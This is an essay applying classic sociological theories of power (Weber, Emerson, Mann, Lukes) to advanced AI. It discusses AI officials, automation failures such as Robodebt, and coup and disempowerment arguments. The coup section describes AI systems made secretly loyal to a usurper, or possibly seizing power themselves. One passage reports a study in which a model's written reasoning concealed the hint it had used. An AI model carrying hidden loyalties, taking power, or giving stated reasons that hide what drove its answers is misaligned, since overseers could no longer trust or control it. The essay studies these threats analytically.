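# Classic theories of the sources of social power, applied to advanced AI

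## Power, its sources, and how to tell what AI does to them

Social power is the ability of a person or group to get its way with other people, whether by command, payment, force, persuasion or control over what those people come to know and want. Sociologists and political theorists have argued for more than a century about the sources of power, meaning the things that supply this ability, such as land, money, armies, public offices and churches. Most of their theories assume that a source of power works only through people, an assumption that hardly needed stating until recently. Some people have to collect the taxes, drive the tanks and turn up for work, and others have to put up with it. Advanced AI means AI systems that can carry out long tasks with little human direction. It puts this assumption in doubt, because a ruler or employer who can get the same work from software has less reason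 to win over the people who would otherwise do it.

### What the word means

The usual starting point is the definition by the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), who in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can get his way "despite resistance", whatever the basis of that probability. Because power is a probability, it comes in degrees and exists before anyone uses it. Because it belongs to a relationship, a castaway alone on an island has none, however strong he is. The German for "despite resistance" is *auch gegen Widerstreben*, which is closer to "even against resistance". On that reading, a ruler whom nobody resists can still have power, as long as he would prevail if somebody did.

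Power, in Weber's sense, can rest on any basis, from physical force to personal charm. He thought this made the concept too broad for most purposes, so he also defined a narrower one, domination, as the probability that a given group of people will obey commands from a given source.

English speakers also use "power" for things that Weber's definition leaves out. The British theorist Steven Lukes distinguishes three uses by their prepositions in a 2025 preface to his book *Power: A Radical View*, available in the magazine Circus Bazaar. Power over others is the ability to bring them under one's control. Power with others is what people have when they act together. Power to do something is the ability to overcome obstacles and bring about a result. One group can have all three at once. A crew of dockers has the power to unload a ship. If all the crews agree to stop work together, they have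 power with one another, and if the shipping companies then give in on wages, the dockers have had power over the companies.

AI can increase people's power to do things without changing their power over others. A tenant who uses a chatbot to understand a lease gains the first kind, but if the landlord has a better chatbot, the balance of power between them may not change. Weber's definition and most of the theories concern power over others, and from here on "power" alone has that meaning.

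Owning a resource is different from having power. A government with 2,000 tanks gets little power from them if the crews refuse to leave their barracks. If the crews will follow orders, the government has power even while the tanks are parked, and exercises it only when it sends them out. Lukes insists on this distinction between having power and exercising it, but adds that the threat of coercion may stop working unless the powerful occasionally carry it out. Counting tanks or data centres therefore measures resources, not power. People have nearly always been needed to put such resources to use, and AI might replace them.

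### Four theories and the people in them

Weber's main work on power, published in 1922, two years after his death, tried to explain why people obey and how rule lasts after the first show of force. He held that ruling a large number of people usually requires a reliable staff to carry out commands. In his account, power depends on these officials and on subjects who submit at least a little voluntarily.

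In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson argued that A has power over B to the extent that B depends on A for something. He meant this to apply to any two parties, from a pair of friends to a pair of states. A's power therefore depends on what B wants and whether B can get it elsewhere. B often controls something that A wants too, which gives B some power over A.

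In *The Sources of Social Power*, whose first volume came out in 1986, the British-born sociologist Michael Mann set out to explain how whole societies developed, starting from prehistory. According to G. William Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Mann traces power to four overlapping networks (ideological, economic, military and political), which are the main ones because they are the most useful ways of organizing people, whatever those people want. The networks are made up of believers, workers, soldiers and officials, and could not exist without them.

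Lukes first published *Power: A Radical View* in 1974 to explain why people comply even when there is no visible conflict. He described three dimensions of power: winning open disputes, controlling which disputes come up, and shaping what people believe and want. On this account, power works through the minds of those who comply. Lukes attributes power to people and groups, and refuses to attribute it to machines or algorithms. In Circus Bazaar he deliberately says almost nothing about what AI will do to power, because he thinks nobody can make confident claims while the change is under way. He does say that AI empowers people with the expertise to use it over people without it.

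### Substitution and amplification

AI can affect a source of power in two ways. It can substitute for people the source used to depend on, so that fewer people can refuse to cooperate. It can also amplify the source, making it more effective while it still depends on the same people.

If AI doubles the output of each official in a government of 10,000, the government becomes far more effective, and all 10,000 can still refuse an order. If AI instead lets 500 officials do the work of all 10,000, only those 500 can refuse. The other 9,500 may vote, march or complain, but the government no longer needs their cooperation to carry out the order.

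The number of officials on the payroll is not quite enough, because it also matters whether their refusal to work would hurt the government. If a government has *n* officials who each do *a* units of work, and it needs *W* units in all, it can lose *n* − *W*/*a* officials before any necessary work goes undone.

| Situation | Officials (*n*) | Work each does (*a*) | Work needed (*W*) | Officials it can spare |
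|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| AI doubles output, and the government does twice as much | 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 | 0 |
| AI doubles output, and the government does no more than before | 10,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| AI lets 500 do the old work | 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 0 |

The third row is hard to classify. It looks like amplification because nobody has lost a job, yet half the officials could walk out and the government would carry on. Amplification preserves officials' power to refuse only if the government finds new work for the extra capacity. Otherwise, substitution has already happened, before any layoffs.

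The last row is also complicated, because each of the 500 now does what 20 people did. 50 refusals therefore stop as much work as 1,000 used to, and 50 people can coordinate more easily than 1,000. But a ruler who needs only 500 officials can choose them from the whole 10,000, pay them very well and watch them closely. The ability to choose probably matters more than the easier coordination, since a ruler who expects resistance can try to hire only people who won't resist. The government may also now depend on the engineers who run the AI system or the company that supplies it.

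So for any source of power the thing to ask is: whose cooperation did it need, and does it still need it?

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

The answer depends partly on what AI systems can finish without help, which is a great deal when the tasks are digital and a computer can check the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the tasks were too short for the newest models.

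METR has since added longer tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and said the models were getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the main result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year.

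An AI system that completes long tasks only half the time is still a long way from replacing an official. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data as of early October, gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of about 17.4 hours at 50% success and only 3.1 hours at 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4-hour estimate is wide, from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. A pensions office can't rely on a system that fails one time in five unless somebody checks its work, and that person still has a chance to refuse. METR warns against reading the horizon as a measure of job automation, because the professionals it times are new to each task, its tasks are tidier than real work, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and aren't scored automatically.

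AI models do worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The two top models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The exact score deserves little weight, because there were only 11 tasks, all from one organization (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But models still fell short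 in a later test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), where neither those two newer systems nor four others met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

The companies' internal figures support the same conclusion, although they are self-reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. That is quick progress, but a model that can finish a week-long benchmark task should do better on tasks that take a few hours.

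The commentator Ramez Naam emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, the latter after his own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Some of the difference arises because METR measures tasks by how long they would take newcomers to the code, and an expert who knows the code is far faster. Naam accepts that this could explain a tenfold gap, but he calculates that the actual gap is more than thirtyfold.

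All of this work is done at a screen. METR's tasks involve no lifting, guarding or nursing, and the evidence on physical work is much thinner. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive, but it was one narrow job in a building designed around it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The score was published with the model's launch. For now, a source of power that needs clerks or programmers is therefore much more exposed to replacement by AI than one that needs soldiers or dockers.

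These numbers are open to question, partly because details of the set-up can greatly change a result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of novel puzzles with software scaffolding from OpenAI and 62.7% with the neutral version. Independent testers also see only what the companies let them see. The UK government's AI Security Institute and METR were among the outside evaluators of Fable 5.2 before its release, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies still decide whether to grant access like METR's.

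The magazine's main example is a study in which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to say so. In Emerson's terms, METR is the dependent party because it wants something only Anthropic can give.

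## Domination and the staff who carry out commands

Anthropic can withhold evidence from METR, but it can't give METR's researchers orders. In Weber's terms, it has power over METR without domination. Weber illustrated the distinction with a big bank that can force smaller ones into a cartel. The big bank has power over the smaller banks, but it dominates them only if its managers can issue orders and expect them to obey, whatever the orders are.

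Domination also requires "a certain minimum of voluntary submission", by which Weber meant that people must have some interest in obeying, even if it is only fear of losing a job. A clerk who carries out an order he thinks idiotic has submitted in this sense, but a prisoner whom guards drag out of a cell has not. An AI system that carries out an instruction hasn't submitted either, unless it has interests of its own. If AI systems have no such interests, then on Weber's definitions a ruler with a million AI officials dominates only the people those officials deal with, and the officials are equipment, like typewriters.

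### Why pay and habit don't secure a staff

A government that imposes a new tax on ten million people needs a staff to work out who owes it, send the bills, hear objections and seize property from people who won't pay. Weber thought such a staff was "normally (not always)" necessary, and AI could make it common to rule without human officials.

A ruler needs obedience from his staff as well as from everyone else, though on a smaller scale. Weber considered habit, affection, ideals and material interest as motives that might bind the staff to him. He thought pay by itself left the relationship unstable. He did not spell out why, but an official who serves only for pay will serve a higher bidder, and the treasury may run dry just when the ruler needs him most. Habit keeps an office running in ordinary times but helps little when two people both claim to be president. Weber concluded that even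 all these motives together were too unreliable, and that a ruler normally also needs his staff to believe he has a right to command them. He called this a belief in legitimacy and presented the claim as a generalization from history.

Rulers claim legitimacy on three kinds of grounds, which real regimes mix. Under legal authority, officials obey a superior because they believe valid rules give that person the right to issue the order. Under traditional authority, retainers obey a chief because his position has always existed, and they owe loyalty to him personally. Under charismatic authority, followers are devoted to a leader whom they consider heroic, holy or otherwise exceptional. These grounds affect how staff can object to an outrageous order. A tax inspector can refuse a minister's order to audit the minister's ex-wife, because the law gives ministers no right to order it. A chief's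 retainer can object only that the chief has broken with tradition, and a prophet's disciple has no rule to appeal to.

Weber thought a ruler could manage without legitimacy in the eyes of his subjects. If they are helpless and his guards share his interests, he need not even pretend to be legitimate. Weber's examples were the Praetorians of ancient Rome and the "red" and "white" guards of his own day. Such a ruler still needs some kind of bond with his guards. AI officials would remove that need for the work they can do. He would still need a few people to keep the computers running, but the motives that Weber considered too weak for a large staff may be strong enough for a small one.

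### AI systems as officials

The staff best suited to legal authority is a bureaucracy, which Weber described as an ideal type, a deliberately exaggerated model against which to measure real offices. In *Weberian Bureaucracy*, Sager and Rosser (2021) complain that later writers have mistaken the model for a description of real offices or a recommendation, and treat it as a checklist that is not very coherent. It still works well enough as a checklist for AI officials, provided we distinguish between the kinds of software that do officials' work. A rule-based program applies a formula written by a person. A scoring model ranks new cases by patterns in old ones. A language model reads the file and writes a decision in prose, as a clerk would.

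Weber's officials follow general rules that people can learn. Rule-based programs do this better than any clerk, but a language model can take in the whole rulebook and still make mistakes in applying it. In his longer essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, Weber added that an agency should regulate matters by general rule, not by a separate command for each case. He associated individual favours and privileges with the personal rule of princes. Such rule was impractical in a large state partly because it took so much labour, and AI removes much of that labour. A ruler could send each of ten million people a different tax demand based on what he thinks of them.

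Officials also keep written files. AI systems do this well, since software can log everything that goes in and out, but people outside the office may not be able to read the log. Weber thought bureaucracies defended the official secret more fanatically than almost anything else.

In Weber's hierarchy, higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal from one to the next. If one official in a hundred misreads a rule, an appeal to a different official will usually fix the mistake. But if copies of one model handle both the claim and the appeal, the second copy is likely to misread the rule in the same way. Also as a safeguard, a superior in Weber's hierarchy normally can't take over a subordinate's work, but a person who writes the instructions for an AI system can do the work of every lower office at once.

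Among the features of Weber's officials, AI has improved fastest in expertise. These officials qualify by examination, and models do very well in examinations. But Epoch AI's tests, in which no model met the standard for an employee, are a better guide to office work.

Weber wanted officials to work without hatred or passion, and thought bureaucracy developed more perfectly the more it became "dehumanized". An AI system has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe. But a scoring model can learn the prejudices in past decisions, and an applicant may be able to sway a language model with cleverly worded text in the application. Irimia and Foster (2025) argue in *Rule by Algorithm* that whatever humanity bureaucracies have comes in through officials' discretion, which is a point in favour of human clerks.

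In Weber's account of bureaucracy, officials own neither their posts nor the equipment they work with. Earlier states often sold offices, or let a tax collector pay a fixed sum and keep whatever else he could collect. Weber thought such arrangements weakened the ruler's control because they gave the collector something like a property right in his post. An AI system owns nothing, so it meets Weber's condition, but a company that rents the system to the government still owns it. A government that relies on rented AI officials is therefore in some ways closer to a king with private tax collectors than to a minister with a civil service.

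An official accepts a duty of loyalty to the purpose of the office, not to whoever is in charge, in return for a secure living. An AI system has no living to secure and can't resign, but companies do train models to refuse some requests. If a model reliably refused illegal orders, 10,000 copies of it would all refuse, while many of 10,000 human officials would go along. That might be a better check on rulers than officials' sense of duty has been, but it is also easier to remove. A ruler would need years to get 10,000 officials to give up their sense of duty, while engineers can retrain one model and replace every copy.

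### Calculability and reasons

Weber thought bureaucracy mattered to modern capitalism mainly because people could calculate its results in advance, and he may have valued it most for that reason himself. Language models are a poor fit because they can decide the same case differently on different runs. Suppose a model gets 95% of yes-or-no benefit claims right and its mistakes fall at random. Two runs on the same claim will then disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). The office can run every claim three times and take the majority, which cuts the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%. But this works only for random mistakes, because a model that misreads a rule will probably misread it all three times.

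Weber was concerned with calculability for both the heads of an organization and the people who deal with it. The heads can predict that the model in this example will get about 50,000 of a million claims wrong, but a claimant knows only that she has a one-in-20 chance of a wrong answer. Human officials also disagree with one another, so AI officials may vary no more than they do. The variation among AI officials is easier to measure, because testers can give a model the same file repeatedly, whereas a clerk would remember it. However, the supplier can change the error rate for everyone overnight by releasing a new version of the model.

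Weber also held that "rationally debatable 'reasons'" stand behind every bureaucratic act: either a rule covers the case, or the official has weighed ends against means. He mentioned the idea of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict, with reasons, at the bottom. Lawyers of his day angrily rejected it. Language models come close to this machine, but the reasons they print may not be what produced the verdict. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better.

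In a single case, I think this matters less than it seems, since people also make up reasons after the fact. An appeal court can check whether the stated reason justifies the decision under the law without knowing what the official was thinking. But that check doesn't catch discrimination. If a model rejects foreign-born applicants more often and gives a plausible reason each time, each letter will pass inspection and the pattern will show up only in the totals.

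### Whoever controls the apparatus

Weber told a conference in Vienna that bureaucracy was as clearly superior technically to other forms of administration as machine tools were to manual work. His speech, printed as *Max Weber on Social “Bureaucratization”* (1909), is mostly a complaint about what this does to officials, whom he pictured as small cogs hoping to become slightly bigger ones. In his essay on bureaucracy, he argued that because a cog can neither start nor stop the machine, the machine will work for anybody who knows how to gain control of it. An occupying army, for example, only has to change the top officials. When Bismarck resigned after decades of picking pliable ministers, he was surprised to see them carry on as if nothing much had happened.

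Weber, citing France, concluded that coups were replacing revolutions that forcibly create entirely new authorities. He thought such revolutions were becoming impossible because the apparatus controls the telegraph and other communications, and nobody can improvise a replacement for it. According to Sager and Rosser, he wrote the essay between 1910 and 1914. His claim held up fairly well in the Russian Revolution soon afterward. Officials in Petrograd went on strike against the Bolsheviks, who nevertheless ended up keeping many of the tsar's staff.

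Bakunin's anarchist followers hoped to end domination by destroying the files. Weber called this naive, because people's habit of following rules would outlast the files. An administration made up of AI systems may be more fragile, because if nobody has done the work by hand for ten years, people will no longer have the habits needed to restore it.

Getting control of the apparatus is not the same as getting one's way, though. Weber described the political master, whether king, president or parliament, as a dilettante facing experts. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and Prussian officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber thought an absolute monarch was especially helpless, because he hears only from his officials, whereas a constitutional king can learn from public criticism. Rulers fight back by setting experts against one another on councils,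 or by promoting ambitious people over awkward ones. Only officials with money of their own can easily risk dismissal. (Being indispensable does not make a group powerful, he added, or slaves would have been powerful.)

The same officials will serve any master and yet defeat his decrees, probably because they rarely contest who is in charge but are very good at weakening particular orders. A ruler who replaced them with AI would get rid of this resistance.

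### The argument that AI makes coups easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use AI to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who try to seize power illegally have needed many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse.
2. AI systems will become able to do the work of most of those others.
3. Whoever controls the systems can make them loyal to one person, openly or in secret.
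4. A few people, in a company or a government, could keep the most capable systems to themselves.
5. So a small group could seize power that it could not have seized before.

In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on himself. A sitting president needs to win over fewer people because he starts with a staff who think he has the right to command. In either case, Weber's theory suggests that most officials will serve whoever ends up in power, which makes human staff a weaker safeguard than the argument assumes.

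Staff sometimes refuse to carry out commands. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp took Berlin with the help of mutinous troops. Civil servants disregarded his orders, the central bank refused to release money to him, and a general strike shut the city down. He gave up after four days. If software had been running the central bank, Kapp would have needed the right credentials instead of willing cashiers. Those could have been easier or harder to get, depending on how many people had to approve a payment.

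The claim that AI could do the conspirators' work is a forecast. Current models fall short on tasks that need judgement, and a coup needs a lot of judgement. It also needs soldiers and weapons to hold buildings. But the length of tasks that AI can finish is growing so fast that it is no longer far-fetched to forecast that AI will be able to run much of an office within a few years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a leader could secure permanent loyalty more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. This is plausible, since people change their minds and a ruler can copy and test software. But he also has to trust it. A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* post pointed out that a usurper can't easily use people to check his AI systems, because most people oppose his plans. He might therefore make it very easy for the systems to take power for themselves.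 This risk should deter him, but only if he believes it is real. A secret loyalty also has to get past everyone who tests the system, including people looking for secret loyalties.

The premise about exclusive access is easiest to picture inside an AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their firm's next system and gradually use it for their own ends. Competition could limit their power, since rival firms have systems of similar ability and governments could turn to them. How much this helps depends on the gap between rivals. If the length of tasks that AI systems can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a firm that is six months ahead has systems that can finish tasks about three times as long, which is a large advantage but hardly enough by itself to overpower a state.

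All of the premises must hold for the conclusion to follow, and the evidence for the later ones is thin. However, Weber's theory suggests that the argument understates one danger. Kapp took Berlin with little trouble, but he couldn't govern it because he had no staff who considered him entitled to command. AI officials would have helped him much more with governing the city than with seizing it, and they would also help an elected leader who oversteps the law without staging a coup.

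### Who the expert is when the officials are models

A master who is a dilettante does not become an expert by replacing his officials with AI. The supplier is one party that might become the expert instead, since it knows how it trained the model and can keep the details to itself. Weber thought that only people in private business knew more than bureaucrats, because mistakes there cost money. He added that secrets were safer in a company's books than in a government's files. A minister who replaces his department with a commercial model may still depend on experts with secrets, but ones he can't dismiss or promote.

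In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues instead that AI agents move leverage to whoever controls their objectives and permissions, who may be a contractor or a fairly junior manager. Shariff, an independent researcher writing about companies, borrows Weber's distinction between a right to command and the probability that anyone will obey. He also argues that firms have long relied on employees' judgement to make up for the gap between authority on paper and authority in practice, and that agents remove this judgement. He has proposed a way to measure the gap but has not yet tested it. His argument fits Frederick's case, although there the officials' judgement kept peasants in serfdom.

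There may also be no expert, since the people who configured a system move on and its builders can't explain a particular decision. Irimia and Foster recall Hannah Arendt's description of bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", in which no one is responsible. They also describe a 1912 cartoon from a British civil service magazine in which one civil servant runs all of Whitehall from a switchboard wired to skeletal clerks. The cartoonists assumed that he would know what the clerks were doing, but the person in charge of an AI system may not know what it is doing.

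AI does help a ruler check on his officials. He can have a system read every file in a department and report what officials have done, which Frederick could not. He can also put the same question to models from rival suppliers and compare the answers, much as kings seated rival experts on their councils. This considerably weakens the official secret, as long as the suppliers don't share blind spots.

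### What governments have automated

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that automation can go badly wrong even when the software is simple and its reasoning is clear. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared what claimants had reported with their annual income in tax records, and where it lacked better information, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and honestly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no job, and the system would bill her for a debt she did not owe.

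Officials used to check such mismatches themselves, and dealt with about 20,000 a year. The automated system sent out up to 20,000 notices a week, and claimants had to prove them wrong. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it before the courts and public anger ended the scheme. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper basis in law. These experts objected but could not stop the scheme. A clerk asking for a payslip could have stopped individual debts, but automation had removed that step.

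People played a larger part than software in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a scoring model to pick out applications that looked risky, and lacking Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials then examined the files by hand without knowing why the model had chosen them. Many parents had to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over something as small as a missing signature. People had set this all-or-nothing repayment policy, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. An early estimate put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model made the effects of a harsh policy worse, but the office still had all its officials, and hardly any of them refused to carry out the policy.

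Governments have since become more ambitious. *Digital technologies, artificial intelligence, and bureaucratic transformation* (2022), published in the journal *Futures*, argues that AI strengthens bureaucracy rather than ending it. The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), first led by Elon Musk, promised the opposite in 2025. Irimia and Foster describe it as a move towards rule by AI, justified as cutting waste, and worry that automated decisions leave people with nobody to appeal to. Much of their evidence comes from novels and films, but they also report Musk's claim that a basic search of the social security database had found 20 million dead people marked as alive. The records lacked a date of death, and almost none of those people were receiving payments. Musk had the data without the officials who knew how to read it, which is roughly what Weber meant by a dilettante.

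A person still has to approve the decisions in most of the work governments have handed to AI. In 2025 the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, announced a six-state trial starting in January 2026, in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A clinician must make any final refusal. The companies earn a share of the savings, so their incentives resemble those of the old tax collectors who kept the surplus.

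Albania appears to have gone furthest. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement and promised that it would keep corruption out of government contracts. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the state's website. Albanian law requires ministers to be human adults. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so companies that want to know why they lost a contract will have to ask his government.

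## Dependence, and what changes when rulers need citizens less

A government that replaced every official with AI would still want things from the rest of the population, mainly work and money. Weber's theory explains fairly well why a staff obeys, but it explains less well why a ruler runs schools or tolerates elections. Emerson's theory suits that question better, because under it the weaker party has some power too.

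### Emerson's formula

Like Weber, Emerson treated power as belonging to a relationship, not to a person. A landlord, for example, can have power over his tenants while his bank has power over him.

Emerson started from dependence. A depends on B more if he badly wants the things B controls, and less if he can easily get them elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts, so a job in a distant city is a weaker alternative than one across the road. Emerson then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, whether or not he ever tries. Two equations link power (*P*) to dependence (*D*):

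- *P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)
- *P*(B over A) = *D*(A on B)

Emerson wrote that one party's dependence on another is directly proportional to how much it wants what the other controls and inversely proportional to how available that is elsewhere. He claimed only the directions of these relationships and left the exact formula to experiment.

If A and B depend on each other equally, their relation is balanced. If they don't, the less dependent party has a power advantage equal to the difference. Parties in a balanced relation can still have power over each other. Emerson compared a pair of casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, two Chicago students who murdered a boy together in 1924. Both relationships could be balanced, but each murderer had a far stronger hold over the other than an ordinary friend has. Emerson therefore added a second measure, cohesion, which is the average of the two dependences.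 Dependences of 10 and 10 give the same power advantage as 1 and 1, which is zero, but ten times the cohesion.

The distinction has held up in later work. Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, report three laboratory experiments supporting the idea that equal power and high total power both make people more likely to stay with a partner when they get a better offer. In *Exchange Interdependence and Interfirm Interaction*, which simulated dealings between firms, the side with a growing power advantage made more demands but did not use more threats or punishments.

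### Bargaining in the laboratory

Emerson and the sociologist Karen Cook tested the theory in 1978 by letting people bargain in small networks. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews this research. Everyone had the same number of possible partners. In the balanced network, all deals were worth the same, and the gap between the central person's earnings and everyone else's shrank to almost nothing. In the unbalanced network, deals with the central person were worth more, and the gap persisted. The central person needed no special talent for bargaining, because the others had more to lose if he dealt with somebody else.

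Cook later helped make the theory's predictions exact. Suppose A and B have 24 points to divide and get none of them if they can't agree. A could get 12 from another partner, and B has no one else. A's dependence on B is what she would lose by walking away, which is her share minus 12. B's dependence on A is his whole share. The theory predicts the split that makes them equally dependent, which is 18 for A and 6 for B, since 18 − 12 = 6. If A's other partner leaves, the theory predicts 12 each.

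People in strong positions earn more than people in weak ones, as the theory predicts, but its predictions of the exact splits are less accurate. When Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, this model came ninth, according to Neuhofer and colleagues. The winning model came from a rival research programme that Willer had helped to found. Emerson's theory is thus a decent guide to who gains when alternatives change, but it predicts the size of the gain poorly. The evidence also comes from small groups of people dividing points, which is very different from a government dealing with millions.

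### A ruler and his citizens

With that caution, we can apply the formula to a ruler and his citizens, using invented numbers. Each side's dependence is how much it wants something, on a scale from 0 to 10, multiplied by the share it can't get elsewhere. A ruler who rates work at 8 and can get a quarter of it without his citizens has a dependence of 8 × 0.75 = 6. Emerson did not propose this rule, but it fits his claim that dependence rises with how much one side wants something and falls as it becomes easier to get elsewhere.

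| What each side wants from the other | Importance | Available elsewhere before AI | Dependence before AI | Available elsewhere with AI | Dependence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler: work | 8 | 25% | 6 | 75% | 2 |
| Ruler: tax revenue | 8 | 25% | 6 | 50% | 4 |
| Ruler: soldiers | 5 | 20% | 4 | 40% | 3 |
| Ruler: information | 5 | 20% | 4 | 80% | 1 |
| **Ruler's total** | | | **20** | | **10** |
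| Citizens: protection | 10 | 10% | 9 | 10% | 9 |
| Citizens: public services | 10 | 40% | 6 | 40% | 6 |
| Citizens: income | 10 | 50% | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| **Citizens' total** | | | **20** | | **20** |

Information here means knowing what people are doing. Rulers used to get it from neighbours and informers, and can increasingly get it from software that reads messages. The need for soldiers falls least because AI has made less progress with physical work.

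The ruler and the citizens start out equally dependent on each other, at 20 each. AI then halves the ruler's dependence but not the citizens', which gives the ruler a power advantage of 10. This happens without the citizens becoming poorer or the ruler passing a law or threatening anyone. Cohesion also falls, from 20 to 15, and if Lawler and Yoon are right, a ruler in that position will be quicker to abandon his citizens for a better alternative.

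Now suppose that AI also takes many citizens' jobs and the state replaces their wages with a monthly payment. These citizens can get only 20% of their income elsewhere, so that line rises from 5 to 8, and the ruler's advantage rises to 13. A generous payment could leave them better off than their old jobs did, but it would still make them more dependent.

Adding up the table's rows assumes that a surplus of one thing makes up for a lack of another, but a ruler with a full treasury and no soldiers may soon lose power. The table also treats the citizens as one party, although a ruler of ten million people would not notice if any one of them stopped cooperating. Finally, it leaves out the AI's supplier. If that is a company, part of the ruler's dependence has moved from his citizens to the company.

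AI that only amplifies people's work would leave the ruler's total at 20, as long as he found a use for the extra output.

### The disempowerment argument in two versions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something like this could happen to all of humanity. They offer two reasons why economies and states mostly give people what they want. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more, though it is easy to miss because every state so far has had it. A government that depends on its people's work has a reason to educate them, and one that sends them to war has a reason to listen to them.

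On this view, AI removes rulers' need for citizens without anybody planning it. Governments adopt AI because rival governments do, because it is cheaper than officials, and because it doesn't build up a power base of its own. Elections could continue while mattering less and less. Kulveit and colleagues also see a problem with the obvious remedy of taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds, which would replace people's economic leverage over the state with the state's economic leverage over them. This is the change from 10 to 13 in the example. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing all this.

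In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on incentives to invest in people. Employers and governments now pay for schooling, wages and welfare partly because they get something back. If their income comes from AI, they will get much less back, and Drago and Laine expect them to spend less on people as a result. They think firms will first freeze entry-level hiring, then lay off increasingly senior staff. On the podcast Limitless, Drago said that powerful people would lose the incentive to care about everyone else, but that they wouldn't necessarily stop caring. He was talking about AI that can do most or all human work, which does not yet exist.

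Both arguments assume that rulers shared power because they depended on their citizens. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Prussia introduced conscription in 1814 but kept a voting system that heavily favoured the rich until 1918. Russia brought in general conscription in 1874, but its people got a national parliament only after the revolution of 1905. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan for the idea that states built schools because they needed educated citizens, but her 2022 article argues that many governments expanded schooling after civil wars because they needed to teach the population obedience.

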